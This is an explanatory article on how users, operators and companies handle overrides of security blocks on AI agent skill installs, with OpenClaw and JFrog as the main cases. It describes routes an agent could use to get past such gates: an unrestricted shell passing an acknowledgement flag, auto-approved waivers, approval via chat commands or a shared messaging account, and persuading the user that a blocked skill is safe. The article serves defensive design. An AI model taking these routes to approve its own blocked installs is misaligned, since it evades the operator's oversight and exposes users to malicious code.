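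Before agents existed, studies of browser warnings and Android permissions had also found that people paid less attention the more often they saw a warning.

Letting any user override a block could make a gate much less effective. In the earlier example of 10,000 skills, 16 were malicious and the scanner blocked about 14 of them. If any user could override a block, and users refused dangerous skills only as often as Anthropic's paid testers refused dangerous commands (13.6 percent of the time), the gate would keep out about two malicious skills instead of 14.

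Users would probably review installation warnings more carefully than command prompts, because the warnings are rarer. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 64 percent of respondents said they look more carefully at requests they did not expect. But this advantage would soon disappear if a scanner flagged a tenth of legitimate skills, because warnings would no longer be rare.

### OpenClaw's scanner and its force flag

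OpenClaw's installer has had several override policies in 2026. Early in the year, its built-in scanner let an installation continue if the scan itself failed. In its release notes for version 2026.3.31-beta.1, OpenClaw (2026) announced that critical findings and failed scans would block plugin installations by default. It warned that some installations that used to work might need an explicit override, such as `--dangerously-force-unsafe-install`.

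Wu Long's experience contradicts those release notes. The complaint is undated, but the error message it quotes comes from the scanner, so it must describe a version that predates the scanner's removal. Neither source explains the discrepancy. The flag may have had a bug, or it may have worked only for some kinds of installation.

In early June, OpenClaw stopped enforcing the scanner's findings. OpenClaw's *2026.6.2* (2026), the release notes for that version, describes the replacement as an install policy that belongs to the operator. The notes do not explain why the developers gave up on the scanner. Agent工坊's *OpenClaw v2026.6.2 安全革命*, a Chinese-language article written with the help of AI, suggests three reasons:

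- The scanner blocked harmless plugins, such as one whose setup script only wrote a configuration file.
- It looked at a plugin's own folder and missed malicious code deep in the plugin's dependencies.
- Security teams could not change its rules, so they had to accept them or turn the scanner off.

The article cites no documented incidents, though the first reason closely matches Wu Long's complaint.

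OpenClaw still accepts the force flag, so old scripts that contain it keep running. The flag has no effect, however, so a publisher no longer gains anything by recommending it.

No flag overrides a block, but operators can write a policy that allows one reviewed version of a plugin that runs shell commands and blocks the rest, which the old scanner could not do.

Everyone else has lost a check, because the policy is off by default. The old scanner was crude, but it ran on every machine. OpenClaw's installation instructions now use the plugin that Wu Long could not install as an example. On a machine without a policy, a malicious plugin containing the same kind of code would also install, unless ClawHub had already caught it. OpenClaw could have avoided much of this loss by supplying a default policy that warned about whatever the scanner used to block.

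### Accepting a warning

OpenClaw can now stop a plugin installation for several reasons, and each has its own way out.

| Why the installation stops | How a person can continue | Command-line option |
|---|---|---|
| The plugin comes from outside ClawHub and OpenClaw's own catalogue | Confirm the source | `--force` |
| The plugin requests capabilities that nobody has accepted | Review and accept them | `--accept-capabilities` |
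| The policy returns "warn" | Type the plugin's name, or choose "Install anyway" in the control panel | `--acknowledge-install-policy-warning` |
| The policy returns "block" or fails | Change or repair the policy | None |
| ClawHub has blocked the release | No way to continue; the publisher has to resolve it with ClawHub | None |

Typing the plugin's name is better than pressing "y" because it takes a moment's thought, which makes people less likely to approve the wrong package by reflex. OpenClaw then runs the policy again on the staged files. This is useful because a person may take several minutes to read the warning, and the files or the operator's rules could change in that time. If the policy now returns "block", the installation stops despite the acceptance.

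The command-line option is much weaker. OpenClaw's manual describes it as explicit approval after review but mentions no check that a review took place. A user can include the option in the first attempt, before the policy has produced a warning. It also applies to every warning raised during the command, so someone who has read one warning about a plugin could accept another about its dependencies without seeing it.

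The manual describes nothing in the installer that would stop an agent with an unrestricted shell from using this option. The policy program cannot easily stop it either, because the sample request in the manual does not identify who ran the command. The program would need that information to apply a rule such as "accept this warning only from the owner."

Operators therefore have to stop the agent outside the installer. They can run the agent's shell in a sandbox that cannot reach OpenClaw's installer, or require a person's approval for shell commands. The simplest solution is a policy that returns only "allow" or "block". Overriding a refusal then means editing the policy, which the agent cannot do if the operator has protected the policy's files and settings.

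This is somewhat less convenient, since the user can no longer accept a minor warning on the spot. But the warning is mandatory for the agent only if the agent cannot accept it itself, so an operator who leaves the agent's shell unrestricted should regard "warn" as only advice to the agent.

Anthropic's auto mode has a similar arrangement for its most serious category of actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service. The reviewing model is meant never to approve these actions, even if the user asks for them. The user can still carry them out, but only by leaving auto mode or running the command personally.

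### A channel the agent cannot operate

The most important condition for a safe override is that the approval arrives through a channel the agent cannot use. GitLab's advisory *GHSA-mqpw-46fh-299h* (17 February 2026) describes a problem with this in OpenClaw's approvals for shell commands. Before version 2026.2.2, a connected program that had permission to write to OpenClaw, but not to settle approval requests, could still approve or deny pending requests by sending a chat command.

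OpenClaw checked for the right permission when a program called the approval function directly. But it ran the chat command with its own higher authority, so the command worked even if the sender lacked that permission. The advisory rates this "confused deputy" flaw 7.2 out of 10 for severity, although an attacker first needed an authenticated connection.

The following month, GitLab's *GHSA-vqvg-86cc-cg83* (2026) reported a similar flaw in chat commands that change OpenClaw's allow lists. The commands did not require administrator permission until version 2026.3.24. In both cases the developers had defined the correct permission but left a second path that did not enforce it. Complete mediation therefore applies to approvals as well as installations, and an operator should test every way of granting an approval.

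Another risk of chat is that agents read and write messages as part of their job. To address this, OpenClaw lets operators list the people whose approvals count on Slack or Telegram. On iMessage, a "Like" reaction to a request approves one command, but only if it comes from a listed approver. OpenClaw ignores reactions from its own account on other devices so that the assistant cannot approve itself.

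Such a list can only identify the account that sent a message. Someone who uses OpenClaw as a personal assistant may have given it access to their own messaging account, so a message from that account would not prove that the person sent it. An override is more trustworthy if it comes from an administrator account whose password the agent has never had, or from a device the agent cannot control.

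A separate approval channel does not stop the agent from persuading its user. The agent may believe a blocked skill's own description and tell the user that the skill is harmless. The approval screen should therefore show the scanner's findings and the package's source and version, without relying on the agent's summary. One developer in Wu and colleagues' survey wanted the agent to "clearly explain what it changed before asking me to approve it". That is reasonable when the agent wrote the code, but the gate should provide the explanation for someone else's package.

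### What an exception should contain

An approval should also name the person who gave it. If a malicious skill gets in, investigators need to know who approved it and why, and people probably take more care over a decision when their name is on it. JFrog's system for ordinary software packages requires a decision owner for manual exceptions, which it calls waivers. The decision owner is a group, so the log should identify the member who approved each waiver.

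An exception should cover one exact version of a skill, because an exception for the skill's name would also admit later updates. JFrog's *Create a waiver request* lists a package's type, name, version and repository as required fields, along with a justification. The exception should also include a hash of the skill's files.

The gate should record each exception somewhere the agent cannot edit. Only 20 percent of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey said they logged or audited their agents' actions, so most would struggle to find out later which installation caused a problem.

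Finally, an exception should expire. It may no longer be needed once the project ends or the scanner's developers correct the false alarm, but nobody is likely to remember to withdraw it. Harness' *Dependency Exemptions* describes a system in which an approver allows a blocked version of a software package for a fixed period, after which the original verdict applies again.

An operator could put all of this into an OpenClaw policy program. The program would read exceptions from a protected file with entries like this one:

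```json
{
  "package": "clawhub:example-helper",
  "version": "1.2.3",
  "sha256": "hash of the reviewed files",
  "approved_by": "Dana Reyes",
  "reason": "Starts other programs by design; code reviewed",
  "expires": "2027-03-01"
}
```

When the scanner flags a package, the program would hash the staged files and return "allow" only if it found an unexpired entry matching that hash. The agent could ask someone to add an entry but could not add one itself. The check would therefore remain mandatory for the agent, although the operator could overrule it.

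The expiry date is harder to enforce than the rest, because OpenClaw does not run the policy on skills that are already installed. After 1 March the program would refuse to install the skill again, but an existing copy would keep working. The operator would need a scheduled task to disable it, or a check each time the agent loads a skill.

### A lone user

Someone who runs OpenClaw at home is the user, the operator and the approver, so no second person can catch a mistake. The conditions can still protect this user from the agent. The main requirement is a second account on the computer, which owns the policy program and the list of exceptions. To allow a refused skill, the user logs in to that account, reads the findings and adds an entry to the list.

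This takes a few minutes, which is acceptable if it happens twice a year. If the scanner blocks a legitimate skill every week, the user will probably turn the policy off. A home user should therefore choose rules that block a skill only for serious findings. The expiry date matters less at home than in a company, but it prompts the user to remove skills they no longer use.

The arrangement does little to protect a user who trusts a malicious skill's description and approves the skill without reading the findings. The delay only gives them a chance to reconsider.

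### A company with waivers

A company can separate the person who wants a package from the person who approves it. In JFrog's product for controlling software releases, one role can request and cancel waivers, and another can approve, reject and later revoke them. Revocation is useful even when a waiver has an expiry date, since the company may learn that a package is dangerous long before then. JFrog gives a vice president of research and development as an example of a suitable person for both roles, so a company should also bar people from approving their own requests.

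A refusal message should include the developer's next step. When JFrog blocks a skill, the message lists each policy that the skill violated. If the scan is still running, the developer sees a message to try again shortly. This prevents some unnecessary waiver requests from developers who only have to wait a few minutes.

A company's waiver settings can undermine limits on who may override a refusal. According to JFrog's *Manage Waivers*, each policy for software packages can forbid waiver requests, send them to the decision owner or approve them automatically. With automatic approval, an agent that can file a request can override the refusal, whatever justification it gives. The company would have a good record of every exception, but no one would review them before they were granted.

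Standing exemptions fail because they apply to skills that nobody has examined. The one for JFrog's Model Governors covers every unknown skill for as long as they hold the role. An administrator can also let a whole project run new skills immediately, though JFrog at least makes this visible by marking it as an override on the skill's page. JFrog's allow list is better in this respect, because each entry specifies a name, version and location and never overrides an active block.

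The main difficulty for a company that follows the rules is handling waiver requests quickly. If a waiver takes a week, developers will look for another way to get the skill. The company needs enough approvers to answer routine requests within hours, and it should count the requests for each security rule. A security rule that leads to many waivers and no confirmed threats probably needs rewriting.

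### An unattended server

When a server runs agents overnight, nobody is there to type a package's name. An administrator may be tempted to add `--acknowledge-install-policy-warning` to the update script so the work can continue. The script would then accept every future warning about any package without anyone reading it, and its log would at best show that the option was present.

OpenClaw's own automatic installations do not accept warnings. They stay blocked if no operator can confirm them, which is the right default for a server. The server keeps its old version of the skill and messages a person, who reviews the new version the next day. If the new version is safe, that person adds an exception from another computer and the server retries the installation.

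The harm from waiting depends on the update. Delaying a new feature is a small inconvenience, but a false alarm could also delay a security fix for a skill that attackers are already exploiting. An organisation that cannot accept this risk needs someone on call who can approve an exception at night. Until that person responds, it is usually safer to disable the vulnerable skill.
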